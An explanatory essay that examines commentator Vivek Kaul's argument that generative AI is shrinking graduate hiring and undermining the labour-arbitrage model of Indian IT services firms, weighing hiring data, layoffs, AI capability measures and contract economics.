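# Vivek Kaul's argument that generative AI could erode India's IT services model

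## Vivek Kaul and how Indian IT services firms make money

Vivek Kaul is an Indian economic commentator who argues that automation, and now generative AI (software that produces text, images and computer code), is ending the Indian IT firms' practice of hiring engineering graduates in bulk. He expects the firms to shrink their workforces mostly by not hiring, and worries about who will do the spending that those graduates would have done if hired. He made the first half of that argument in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

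Kaul is a journalist. Kaul's website lists senior posts at two newspapers, *Daily News and Analysis* and *The Economic Times*, followed by freelance writing for *Mint*, the BBC, *Dainik Jagran*, Newslaundry and *Bangalore Mirror*. It also lists a podcast, Econ Central, with Amit Varma. The online bookseller Thuprai says Kaul has also written for Equitymaster, an investment-research publisher. The five books on Kaul's site are about money and the state. The *Easy Money* trilogy (2013 to 2015) traces the history of money and banking up to the 2008 financial crisis, *India's Big Government* (2017) criticises an intrusive state, and *Bad Money* covers bad loans at Indian banks.

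None of those is about software, and Kaul's method reflects that. He draws on economic historians and the business press, without surveys or company data of his own, so the Indian numbers in his columns are only as reliable as the newspapers and industry reports they come from. A few weeks before the main AI column, Kaul (2026) had called India's love of gold a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is good for each member is good for the whole group. The AI column applies the same idea to firms that cut staff.

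Kaul made the case in five texts, and the account of Kaul's position rests on them:

- *Who Will Survive the Coming Jobs Crisis?* (2017), *Bangalore Mirror*, July 12, 2017: IT firms will hire fewer people instead of sacking them en masse.
- *The hype around AI is a trillion-dollar lie* (2026), Newslaundry, March 30, 2026: AI will change work, but more slowly than the people selling it promise.
- *Will AI destroy jobs?* (2026), Newslaundry, April 2, 2026: yes, gradually, and nobody can guarantee that new jobs will arrive in time.
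- Newslaundry's *AI’s ‘magical’ future* (2026), April 14, 2026: an interview with Manisha Pande about lost jobs, spending and taxes.
- *AI Doesn't Take Toilet Breaks, It Doesn't Spend Money Either* (2026), BasisPoint Insight, June 3, 2026: the fullest statement about Indian IT hiring, and about what lost pay does to demand.

The titles of Kaul's essays are more alarming than their forecasts. In the April essay, which The News Minute republished, he expects an effect that is "incremental rather than big bang", possibly until the end of this decade. He thinks AI can be overhyped and already be closing off careers, because a firm that skips a year's recruitment makes no announcement and lays nobody off.

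In the June column, Kaul says a "formula" that worked from the mid-to-late 1990s has broken. Students got into an average-to-good engineering college, an IT company hired them along with their classmates, and they lived happily ever after. Kaul adds that the formula had been weakening for years, because colleges turned out too many engineers with poor skills and the firms could get even the slightly good ones for very little. Kaul made the same complaint in the 2017 column, writing that entry-level pay had hardly moved and that a trainee engineer could probably earn more by owning and driving an Uber. So by Kaul's account the trouble started well before generative AI, which matters for any estimate of how much of it AI caused.

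### What the client buys

Kaul writes about the hiring end of this business and says little about its contracts. Other writers supply that part.

Indian IT services firms write, test, run and support software for client companies, mostly abroad. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, a report by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, describes a typical small job. A client wants a custom dashboard, a screen that brings its business data together. Before generative AI, a mid-sized Indian firm would assign a team of developers and testers to it for six to eight weeks. They would write the standard code behind the screens, design the links to other systems, and test, document and install the result. The software would then need maintenance, which is a large part of the industry's work.

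Business process outsourcing (BPO), a related business, involves doing a client's routine office work, such as payroll, accounting or call-centre support. NITI Aayog gives the example of an online shop whose contact centre takes thousands of queries a day. First-line agents tell callers where an order is, how to return it and when the refund will arrive, and they escalate difficult cases.

Work like this can be done anywhere with a good connection, so it went where trained people were cheap. A commentator in The News' *Is AI killing India’s IT future?* describes the one product India sold for 30 years as "low-cost, English-speaking, technically trained labour". Kashish, who follows company earnings calls for the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, says firms take work that costs $150 an hour in New York, give it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keep the difference. Profiting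 from this gap in labour costs between rich countries and India is usually called labour arbitrage, the term that Business Today's *How India’s IT sector is facing up to the AI threat* uses.

Foreign clients outsourced engineering design in the same way. MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI* (2017) opens with K.S. Sunil Kumar, who designed aerospace components at Tech Mahindra, one of the big IT firms. Clients in North America and Europe specified the materials available for a hinge, the load it had to bear and its target cost, and Kumar mocked up options on a computer. In April 2017, two days after Kumar was promoted, the company's human resources department phoned and asked Kumar to resign. The worry therefore predated Kaul's *Bangalore Mirror* column, which came out three months later.

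### The staffing pyramid

Part of an Indian IT services firm's margin comes from cheap labour in India, and the rest depends on the mix of junior and senior staff. The firm staffs its projects as a pyramid, with many low-paid juniors at the base, fewer experienced engineers above them and a handful of managers at the top. If the client pays an agreed rate for the team, the firm earns more when juniors work more of the hours.

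Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an hour of a junior's time costs the firm 1 unit, a mid-career engineer's 3 and a manager's 6. A team of 70 juniors, 25 mid-career engineers and 5 managers then costs 70 + 75 + 30 = 175 units an hour. A team of the same size with 40 juniors, 50 mid-career engineers and 10 managers costs 40 + 150 + 60 = 250 units, which is 43% more. Unless the client agrees to a higher rate, the extra cost reduces the firm's margin.

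Juniors gain experience and want raises, so if a firm stops recruiting at the bottom of the pyramid, its average employee gets older and more expensive every year. To keep the pyramid's shape, the firms returned to campuses each season to hire freshers, the Indian term for graduates hired into a first job. *The Great Indian IT Crash*, an NDTV opinion piece, compares the campuses of that period to conveyor belts turning out "Level 1 coders" who could go straight into testing software or logging support tickets.

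Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest Indian IT services firm, had about 460,000 employees with less than five years' experience, according to Zerodha's *TCS layoffs and the ghosts of past*, and paid them much less than their seniors. Zerodha attributes the large share of junior employees mainly to over-hiring, so the figure probably overstates how junior the company's workforce normally was.

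### Why revenue grew with headcount

Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology policy adviser, reduces 30 years of the industry to one sum in NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip*:

**revenue = people × hours × hourly rate**

In an illustrative contract, a firm assigns 100 people to a client, each works 160 hours a month, and the client pays $30 an hour. The monthly bill is 100 × 160 × $30 = $480,000. The client signs because the same 16,000 hours would cost $2.4 million at Kashish's New York price.

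If the firm wants 10% more revenue, it can't get much of it by billing more hours per engineer, because working hours are limited. Raising the rate is hard when several rivals sell nearly the same service from the same cities. The remaining option is to hire more engineers. Ten more bring in another $48,000 a month, and they cost the firm very little if it recruits them on campus.

The firm also has to recruit and train those engineers before it can bill for them, so hiring tends to come before revenue. For nearly three decades, Kashish writes, headcount was a leading indicator of revenue at every large Indian IT firm. Investors could use recruitment numbers to forecast revenue, and families could expect a good year for the industry to be a good year for graduates. Kaul's formula for a middle-class life depended on the same hiring that produced the firms' revenue.

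This calculation is a simplification. *GenAI Recodes Indian IT Shift*, a news report for *Mint* (Bardia, 2025), says that companies such as Infosys and TCS typically bill "based in part" on the number of people deployed. Other contracts fix a price in advance, but a firm that quotes a fixed price for labour-heavy work still has to estimate how many people it will need and for how long, so it usually does the same calculation internally.

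### How big the industry is

Nasscom, the industry's lobby group, gives the latest figures in *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). It estimates revenue of $315 billion in FY26, the Indian financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports. Its estimate of 6.1% growth depends on a revised figure for the previous year, which Nasscom had raised from $282.6 billion to $297 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Indian tech industry revenues to grow 6.1% to $315 bn in FY26*.

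Kaul's argument concerns only part of the $315 billion. IT services account for $149 billion and BPO (which Nasscom calls BPM) for $59 billion, together about two-thirds of the total. Engineering and product research makes up $63 billion, software products $23 billion and hardware $21 billion. Nasscom also counts global capability centres, the Indian offices that foreign companies own and staff themselves instead of hiring an outside IT firm. If a client moves its work from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys loses the contract but the national total may not fall.

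Nasscom counted 5.95 million employees in FY26, up from 5.82 million a year earlier, according to Outlook Business. Dividing revenue by the FY26 count gives about $53,000 per employee. One person on the illustrative contract brings in $57,600 a year, so the $30 rate is at least roughly realistic, though the average also includes hardware and much other revenue.

That is about 1% of India's workforce, assuming a workforce of roughly 600 million people. NITI Aayog puts tech services at 13% of "the total workforce", with 7.5 to 8 million employees in 2023, but that would imply that India has only about 60 million workers. The 13% figure makes more sense as a share of formal jobs, those with contracts and benefits, and the commentator in The News does say that the industry provides one in eight of those. Although the industry employs a small share of Indian workers, it is a very large employer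 of graduates who want a salaried career.

The sector's share of output is also larger than its share of jobs. NITI Aayog's *India’s Technology Services* (2026) puts the sector at nearly 7% of GDP and the US share of its exports at almost 60%, so decisions in American companies' technology departments affect Indian campuses fairly directly.

The best-known firms are TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. NDTV reported that TCS employed 584,519 people at the end of March 2026. Kashish puts the large firms' combined workforce at about two million.

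### Where generative AI comes in

Generative AI can write and fix routine code, produce tests and documentation, and answer first-line questions at support desks and call centres. Firms mostly give these jobs to people in their first years, so the base of the pyramid is affected first. Experienced staff more often work out what a client needs or get a new system to run alongside old ones. NITI Aayog found smaller gains in that work in pilot projects, though the pilots date from 2025 or earlier and the models have improved a great deal since. ICRIER's *AI and Jobs*, a survey of 651 Indian IT firms, also finds that generative AI brings rapid productivity gains in the activities these firms sell. Under the revenue formula, work that needs fewer people brings in less money unless the rate goes up.

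India's finance ministry shares Kaul's concern. Its yearly Economic Survey, quoted in NDTV's *Techie Jobs At Risk*, warns that "the historical back-office model is under threat". Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of Infosys, calls the fear of job losses "hogwash" in Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026) and expects AI to bring IT firms more work.

The dispute is over three questions. The first is why the firms are hiring fewer graduates, since over-hiring and weak demand abroad could explain much of what Kaul attributes to AI. In The Morning Context's *Indian IT companies are rethinking the staffing pyramid ahead of AI disruption*, Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, says the true impact of AI on jobs "is not here yet". The second is how much and how fast AI will reduce the firms' business, on which Nilekani and Kaul disagree most. The third is what happens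 to the wider economy, and especially to cities like Bengaluru, Pune and Hyderabad, if the firms no longer pay wages to so many young engineers.

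## Why IT firms are hiring fewer graduates

In his July 2017 *Bangalore Mirror* column, Kaul gave a political reason for expecting fewer hires instead of mass sackings. When an Indian company dismisses thousands of people at once, local politicians get involved and the company gets a lot of bad press. If it recruits less, its workforce still shrinks as people leave. Kaul thought the IT firms had been doing this for a few years, citing flat entry-level pay and unfilled seats at engineering colleges in several states. A reader had asked when machines would take over the jobs, and Kaul wrote that he did not know.

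Flat pay and empty seats at engineering colleges are not good evidence of automation. Pay stays flat whenever applicants outnumber jobs, and a state with too many engineering colleges will have empty seats even without automation. The column's prediction about how firms would shrink is more useful, because readers can check it against later events.

By June 2026, Kaul was arguing in BasisPoint Insight that the formula of an engineering degree followed by mass recruitment no longer worked. He attributes this to AI being good at the routine, repetitive work that juniors do. He quotes the writer Jamie Bartlett to that effect, along with a more cautious report from the Bank for International Settlements, which says junior workers "may remain more exposed" if their jobs contain a lot of such work. Pai (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Great AI Shake-Up*, a column for *Mint*, calling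 the industry's pyramid outdated and warning that firms could fade into obscurity unless they replaced it.

### The figures in the 2026 column

Kaul writes that fresher intake fell from about 380,000 in 2021-22 to about 120,000 in 2024-25. He took these figures from *The Economic Times*, which got them from staffing firms. The 2021-22 figure is uncertain, because The Hans India's *Tepid campus hiring reflects changing contours of IT industry* cites the staffing firm Xpheno for a peak of 600,000 that year.

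The choice of 2021-22 as the base year matters more, because it was the peak of a hiring boom caused by clients rushing to digitise during the pandemic. According to HirePro's *How campus hiring by IT, ITeS firms is down to its lowest*, the industry usually hires 240,000 graduates a year from campuses, but in 2021 it hired that many in one quarter. Hiring 120,000 is therefore a fall of half from a usual year, compared with two-thirds in Kaul's comparison. HirePro, which sells recruitment software, puts the low point at 60,000 in FY24. That year began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and firms had hardly any AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves).

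A fall of half is still very large in a country that produces about 900,000 engineering graduates a year, 230,000 of them in computer science, according to Deccan Herald.

Kaul's figure for Infosys is much firmer, because *Mint* calculated it from the company's annual filings. He writes that the share of employees under 30 fell from 60% in 2021-22 to 51% in 2025-26. People Matters' *Infosys sees lowest proportion of under-30 employees in 15 years* reports that 166,636 of 328,594 employees were 30 or younger in March 2026. TCS's workforce aged even faster, from 59% under 30 in FY22 to 47.7% in FY25, according to The Wire. But Infosys's workforce was ageing before ChatGPT existed. Outlook Business notes that people aged 30 or below made up at least two-thirds of it until FY18, so the share had already dropped by more than six points by FY22. The share also depends on who leaves, and People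 Matters mentions young engineers who prefer startups, product companies and capability centres.

Kaul then cites *The AIdea of India*, a report by the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) and the consultancy EY, for the claim that technology services firms have already cut 20-25% of entry-level roles through automation and AI. This is the weakest of his figures for IT firms. The report uses the vague word "consolidated" for what many firms have done to that share of roles, and it credits "industry observers and media reports", citing two news stories from the summer of 2025 in its notes. SightsIn Plus' *Shrinking IT Entry-Level Jobs in India, Need for New Talent Models* (2025) wrongly presents the 20-25% as a result of EY's survey of 200 Indian companies for the report. Kaul's example of a large firm that cut entry-level recruitment by nearly 30% and raised mid-career hiring by 20% comes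 from the same page of the CII-EY report, which doesn't name the firm and gives "EY analysis" as the source.

Kaul also cites a *Mint* report that Reliance Industries may have hired up to 90,000 fewer people in 2025-26 than the year before. He concedes that Reliance is not an outright technology firm. It runs refineries, shops and a mobile network, and still hired more than 100,000 people that year, so the example adds little to an argument about software jobs.

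### Over-hiring, weak demand and capability centres

Over-hiring explains the first part of the slump well. TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra together added 85,820 people, net of departures, in the first three months of 2022 and 34,713 between July and September, according to the rating agency ICRA. They then shrank for seven quarters in a row, losing about 80,000 people by June 2024. The first of those quarters began two months before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI cannot have started the decline. HirePro says the firms had also paid the freshers of 2021 almost double the normal salary, because employees were resigning quickly and graduates had plenty of offers.

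A correction should eventually end, though. If 240,000 is a normal year, the industry hired between 140,000 and 360,000 too many freshers in 2021-22, depending on which estimate of the peak is right. It then hired about 60,000 in FY24 and 120,000 in FY25, and The Hans India reports that many analysts expected no change in FY26. That would be 420,000 fewer than normal over the three years. The numbers are rough and come from firms that count differently, but they suggest that the industry had offset its excess hiring by March 2026 at the latest.

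Yet recruitment plans have not recovered. TCS, Infosys and Wipro planned to hire more than 70,000 freshers in FY26, according to BasisPoint Insight's *What Got You Here, Won’t Get You There*. Their FY27 targets total about 52,500, based on company figures in Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

Weak demand can explain why the slump has lasted. Kamal Karanth, Xpheno's co-founder, told Business Today (2026) that the drop in fresher intake resulted from pressure on revenue, costs and margins since the second half of 2022. Ten thousand freshers cost around 4 billion rupees in salaries, or 400,000 rupees each, before any training. A firm that is sure of its next contracts can afford to pay them while they wait for a project. Otherwise, it will wait for the contract and then hire someone experienced.

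Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight makes this point more sharply in Business Standard. Vasu expects the top five firms' headcount to grow 3-4% this year, in an industry whose revenue is growing 2-4%, and calls the relation between headcount and revenue "largely still linear". If AI were already replacing many employees, revenue should be growing faster than headcount. EY claims that this has begun to happen, and that some firms with plenty of business are hiring fewer graduates because AI now does the entry-level work. Vasu's numbers don't show that across the industry, though it could be happening at particular firms.

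A third explanation is that capability centres are taking on tasks that foreign companies used to outsource to IT firms, as Analytics India Magazine reports. This could reduce hiring at IT firms even without AI or a fall in demand for Indian engineers. Nasscom's figures for the whole sector, including the centres, are consistent with this explanation. Outlook Business reports that the sector's workforce grew from 5 million in FY21 to 5.8 million in FY25, although the big five were shrinking for nearly two of those years.

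Recent evidence for this explanation is weaker. In October 2025 openings at IT services firms were down 24% from a year earlier, while the centres showed only limited growth, according to Xpheno figures in People Matters. The centres have also cut jobs. Visa laid off staff in India in July 2026, according to NDTV. Some work is also moving back to IT services firms. In October 2026 TCS announced that it would take over the Indian capability centre of the American retailer Best Buy.

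Most signs of AI's own effect date from late 2025 onwards. In December 2025, analysts at BMO Capital Markets wrote that Infosys "expects to hire fewer freshers in the future, enabled by higher productivity". Bardia (2025), in *Infosys plans to cut fresher hiring as automation grows*, calls this the first explicit forecast of its kind from an Indian IT firm. After the TCS layoffs, Neeti Sharma of TeamLease Digital had said that the true impact of AI was still to come. In October 2026 she told Business Standard that AI was reducing the need for routine work in software maintenance, manual testing and support. AI was probably a small cause of the hiring slump before 2025 and has been a growing one since, though nobody has measured its share.

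### Headcount in 2026

Press totals for the industry's headcount often contradict each other, so the table uses the companies' own quarterly numbers, as reported in Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). TCS added 4,258 people in Q2; the 4,458 in the headline is a misprint. The September 2025 total for TCS comes from People Matters, and the number of Infosys freshers comes from Business Standard.

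| | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 | Net change, April–September 2026 | Freshers who joined, April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 584,519 | 598,056 | +13,537 | about 24,000 |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 328,594 | 332,542 | +3,948 | 8,000 |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 227,181 | 230,339 | +3,158 | 7,192 |

Wipro's headcount dropped sharply in the September quarter. Business Standard reports that the top five firms gained a net 16,055 people in the half-year. The three firms in the table gained 20,643, so Wipro and Tech Mahindra must have lost about 4,600 between them. NDTV's figure for April to June, a net loss of 9,100 people at TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro, doesn't fit because it would mean Wipro lost about 14,600 people in three months.

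The last column doesn't fit Kaul's argument well. These three firms took on about 39,000 freshers in six months but grew by fewer than 21,000, so among experienced staff, about 18,500 more people left than joined. This is partly normal for a pyramid-shaped workforce, in which graduates replace the people who leave. But Sharma says that firms are laying off more people than they replace, particularly those with five to 12 years' experience, while hiring for AI, cloud and cybersecurity roles grows at about 16% a year. In 2026, AI therefore seems to be pushing mid-career staff out of their jobs at least as visibly as it is keeping graduates from being hired.

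### The TCS layoffs and Infosys's recruitment

Kaul's 2017 prediction had one large failure. In July 2025, TCS announced it would lay off about 12,200 people, 2% of its workforce, mostly in middle and senior management. The company blamed skill mismatches and denied that AI productivity gains were the reason, but the experts Deccan Herald consulted saw the cuts as the start of a trend.

TCS and its critics disagree about how many people it dismissed. Its headcount fell by 19,755 between July and September, but Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) points out that this figure includes people who left voluntarily. In People Matters, the company's head of human resources says it "released" about 6,000, and a union accuses it of playing the number down. Business Standard later described this as a layoff of nearly 20,000, which counts people who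 resigned as dismissed.

Kaul's reasoning has held up better than his forecast. Zerodha argues that TCS long put off these layoffs because they would be political and damage the Tata brand. It also doubts that AI was the cause, since mid-sized competitors were doing very well at the time and had never built up TCS's surplus of project managers without technical depth. Indian IT firms had also pushed people out before 2025, and MIT Technology Review describes a wave of layoffs in 2017, the year of Kaul's column. Firms seem willing to dismiss people when they have to, but so far the layoffs have been small compared with the drop in graduate hiring.

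Infosys, by contrast, increased its graduate hiring. It hired 15,000 graduates in FY25, by Bardia's account, and reportedly met its target of at least 20,000 in FY26, an increase of at least a third in a year when Kaul's formula had supposedly stopped working. Management expected to hire as many in FY27. Infosys told investors in October 2025 that its total headcount had risen by more than 8,000 in a quarter, but it fell by over 8,400 between January and March 2026. Business Today's *Infosys headcount falls by over 8,400 in Q4, workforce at 328,594* (2026) attributes the fall to softer demand and a sharper focus on productivity.

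Infosys hired 20,000 graduates, yet its workforce still got older. Its 166,636 younger employees are mostly between 22 and 30, and if their ages are spread evenly, about 18,500 of them pass 30 every year. The 20,000 hires barely replace them, even before counting resignations. A firm of that size can therefore recruit many graduates and still be moving away from the staffing pyramid.

### The diamond-shaped workforce

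Consultants call the new workforce structure a diamond, with fewer juniors at the bottom and more mid-career staff in the middle. Kaul doesn't think it can last. Following Bartlett, he argues that entry-level jobs are also where people pick up unwritten know-how and judgement. A firm that stops hiring juniors will run out of experienced staff a few years later.

A diamond-shaped workforce can last only if firms promote juniors fast enough to replace the experienced staff who leave. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 30 juniors and 70 more experienced staff. If 13% of the experienced staff leave each year, roughly the current rate at TCS and Infosys, the firm has to replace nine people. If juniors spend three years at the bottom, the firm can promote ten a year, which is enough as long as hardly any juniors leave and three years is long enough to learn the work. With 20 juniors and 80 experienced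 staff, it would need ten replacements a year but could promote fewer than seven. Kaul's objection is therefore right for firms with very few juniors, but too strong for firms with a moderately small number. AI could also make experienced staff harder to replace by doing the tasks on which juniors used to learn.

Some people in the industry agree with Kaul. EY, which describes the diamond favourably, asks on the same page who will be "building judgment" if AI does all the grunt work. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How AI is changing the nature of entry level work* (2026), which draws on an article by Kathryn Diaz, chief people officer of the IT firm Cognizant, warns that companies that pull back on junior hiring may overload experienced employees and weaken the transfer of knowledge.

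The firms' answers vary in quality. TCS (2026) tells graduates that "every job is an AI job" and that those it meets at job fairs are hopeful, which doesn't address the problem. EY proposes rotating employees through hands-on work and keeping some slow processes so that people can learn from them. That might work, but it would reduce the savings from AI. The most convincing answer is that TCS, Infosys and HCLTech are still recruiting thousands of graduates, which suggests that they don't intend to do without entry-level staff.

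A firm can also hire its mid-career staff from competitors, as the one in EY's example did. Not every firm can do this at once, because some have to hire and train those people as new graduates first. Foreign technology companies are unlikely to do that training instead. Fortune (2025) cites a finding by the investment firm SignalFire that the 15 largest have cut their hiring of new graduates by more than half since 2019.

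## How far and how fast AI will cut into the firms' business

Kaul warns about lost careers but doubts that AI will change work as fast as its sellers promise, as he argued in Newslaundry on March 30, 2026. The pace matters to the IT firms, which have time to find new work if they lose a few per cent of their old work each year, but probably don't if they lose half of it in two years.

### Why Kaul expects a slow change

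Kaul first argues, following the historian David Edgerton, that a technology's promoters set the terms of debate because they gain the most if buyers believe them. His example is Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that a machine as intelligent as an average human was three to eight years away. This is a good reason to distrust sellers' forecasts, but it doesn't show that today's forecasts about AI are wrong.

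His historical argument is stronger. A technology can improve quickly while firms adopt it slowly, because they have to retrain people and reorganise work around it. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but its main boost to productivity came about eight decades later. A machine also has to be cheaper than whatever it replaces. In 1921 American farms had 17 million horses and 246,139 tractors, which Kaul attributes to cheap rural labour.

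Companies are still spending heavily on AI. The consultancy BCG says they expect to double their AI budgets in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue. Kaul argues that chief executives are protecting their jobs, which they will keep if they waste money on AI along with every rival but may lose if they stay out and their rivals succeed. He adds that even AI that works badly helps companies hold wages down, because they can threaten to replace workers with something cheaper. Clients can make the same threat to an IT firm, though Kaul doesn't discuss this.

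### What the return figures measure

Kaul uses two figures to show that AI spending has brought companies little. The first comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, which found that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. According to Kaul, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects and interviewed representatives of 52 organisations. If the 95% rests on the interviews, the successful 5% is two or three organisations. Publicly disclosed projects aren't a random sample. The AI tools these organisations were using are also now more than a year old.

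According to the second figure, from the research firm Gartner via a Forbes.com article, one in 50 AI investments brings "transformational value" and one in five brings any measurable return. Kaul gives no sample size and no definition of "transformational". Gartner's figure is a share of investments, whereas NANDA's is a share of organisations. If each investment has a one-in-five chance of bringing a return, independently of the others, a company that makes five has a 67% chance of at least one success. That is hard to reconcile with NANDA's figure of 95% of organisations getting no return.

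McKinsey's yearly survey is a better source. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 37% of respondents credit AI with at least some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Benaich (2026) writes in *AI adoption in 2026* that the survey ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. These are respondents' own estimates, and "some effect" may be tiny, but 37% is still far higher than 5%.

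The survey supports Kaul's view of how fast AI will cut into the firms' business. Although 80% of respondents say that AI has made them personally more productive, the share who see an effect on profits hasn't changed. Job cuts have also come more slowly than managers expected. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half that share now report a decline.

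### What AI can do now

AI itself has improved much faster than steam engines or tractors did. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when an AI has a 50% chance of solving it (Fithian 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). About three weeks before Kaul's essay, METR's Ajeya Cotra put the longest time horizon at roughly 12 hours, up from about five in January. The 12-hour estimate is noisy, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

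Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. The custom dashboard in NITI Aayog's example took a team six to eight weeks, but much of that work consists of pieces a person could finish in three days. At a 50% success rate, someone still has to check each piece. The models are also weaker on tasks whose results can't be tested automatically. METR asked them to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Software that can be tested automatically is close to the best case for AI, and juniors at Indian firms write a lot of it.

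This evidence weakens Kaul's comparison with Watt's engine, though it doesn't refute his distinction between invention and adoption. Engineers of Watt's time lacked the tools to build his engine precisely, whereas clients can already buy AI that does days of programming. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large enterprises say they are rolling out coding agents widely.

A client's profits from AI also don't reliably predict how AI will affect its suppliers. A bank may earn nothing from its own AI projects and still notice that its IT firm now needs fewer hours to maintain the same software. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents. Nilekani expects this shift from buying to building to favour companies like Infosys, but clients' own engineers could build the software instead.

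### Whether cheap labour protects Indian firms

The tractor example ought to fit India well, because labour there is cheap. An engineer on the illustrative contract costs the client $4,800 a month (160 hours at $30). An AI tool that saves a quarter of those hours is worth $1,200 a month to the client, compared with $6,000 if the engineer worked in New York at $150 an hour. The tool is worth even less to the Indian firm. A fresher on 400,000 rupees a year costs it about $370 a month at 90 rupees to the dollar, so saving a quarter of the fresher's time is worth about $90. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents also say that AI's running costs have limited their use of it.

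The comparison fails because an American farmer paid for the horses and chose when to replace them, whereas in outsourcing the client makes much of that choice. The client compares the price of AI with the $30 an hour on its bill, not with the fresher's wage. AI is also getting cheaper. Rohit Tandon of the consultancy Deloitte says in Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026) that open models, which anyone can download and run, now cost a fraction of what closed ones do. Firms can also rent AI by the task, whereas a farmer had to buy a whole tractor.

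Cheap labour protects Indian firms better against engineers in New York, who can use the same AI. If AI cuts the hours on the contract by 25% in both places, the monthly cost falls from $2.4 million to $1.8 million in New York and from $480,000 to $360,000 in India. Outsourcing then saves the client $1.44 million a month, down from $1.92 million. If AI cut the hours by 90%, outsourcing would save only $192,000 a month, and the client might prefer to keep a small team of its own. Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that some clients have already brought work back in-house because of AI.

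### The same contract with AI

If the Indian firm bills by the hour, that 25% cut in hours reduces its monthly revenue from $480,000 to $360,000. It would then need a third more work at the same rate to recover the loss. A client with a fixed software budget might spend its savings on new projects or keep them.

Under a fixed price, the firm gains at first. Suppose each hour costs it $22.50. Before AI, the 16,000 hours cost $360,000 and leave a profit of $120,000, a margin of 25%. With AI, the firm needs only 12,000 hours, so its cost falls to $270,000 and its profit rises to $210,000, not counting what it pays for the AI. It keeps that gain until the contract comes up for renewal and the client asks for a discount. If they agree on 20% off, monthly revenue falls to $384,000 and profit to $114,000. Compared with before AI, revenue is then 20% lower and profit 5% lower, but the margin is higher,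 at almost 30%.

A 20% discount is realistic. Kashish reports that C. Vijayakumar, the chief executive of HCLTech, told investors that a deal once worth $100 million would now bring in perhaps $80 million. Infosys's finance chief said that productivity gains on existing work would largely go back to clients. Such discounts also help to explain why healthy margins are poor evidence that AI isn't harming a firm. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that TCS had an operating margin of 24% and Infosys 21% in the September 2026 quarter, both unchanged.

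Renewals also spread the losses over time. If contracts last five years, a fifth of them expire each year, and a 20% discount at renewal reduces revenue from existing work by 4% a year. Vijayakumar's forecast is similar. He thinks AI could disrupt 40% of the industry's work, which could then shrink by 3-5% a year for a few years. For HCLTech as a whole he expects a drag of 2-3% a year, which implies that about 60% of its business is exposed. So Kaul may be right that the change will be gradual even if clients adopt AI quickly, because many of them can't reopen a contract until it ends.

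### The case that the firms will be fine

Nasscom argues that AI creates work for IT firms as well as automating it. Before a company can use AI widely, someone has to modernise its old software, put its data in order, secure the new systems and supervise the AI agents. Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution* (2026) reports Nasscom's estimate that this work could add $300-400 billion to the spending open to technology services firms worldwide by 2030. Tech Mahindra's chairman, Anand Mahindra, made the same argument to shareholders in July. IANS's *AI will transform, not diminish, India's IT services industry* (2026) reports that he called deploying AI an integration job, since most companies have ageing systems and scattered data.

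Buyers' behaviour gives this some support. Marginal Revolution's *Some more slow take-off, driven by start-ups* (2026) quotes a March 2026 report in *The Economist* that clients often find their AI plans too ambitious and end up hiring as many outsourced coders as before. The magazine's source was executives, who have an interest in saying so. Kaul and Nasscom agree about the obstacles. Kaul expects them to delay job losses, and Nasscom expects its members to earn money by removing them.

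How much Indian firms could gain is less certain. Nasscom's $300-400 billion is an estimate of possible worldwide spending. If Indian firms won 20% of it, about India's present share of the global technology services market according to Huxiu, they would gain $60-80 billion a year by 2030. That is a large amount compared with the $208 billion the industry earns from IT services and BPO. But AI services earned only $10-12 billion when Nasscom made its estimate in June, and some of the new work will replace old work for the same clients.

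Devina Mehra, who was writing research reports on these companies in the late 1990s, makes a different objection. In *The Indian IT services model has finally begun to falter*, a *Mint* column published days after TCS announced its layoffs, Mehra (2025) argues that people confuse the industry's outlook with the jobs it provides, which are "two completely different things". This is a good answer to anyone who takes layoffs as proof that the business is failing, but it doesn't answer Kaul, who worries mainly about the jobs, because both would be right if the firms prospered with fewer employees.

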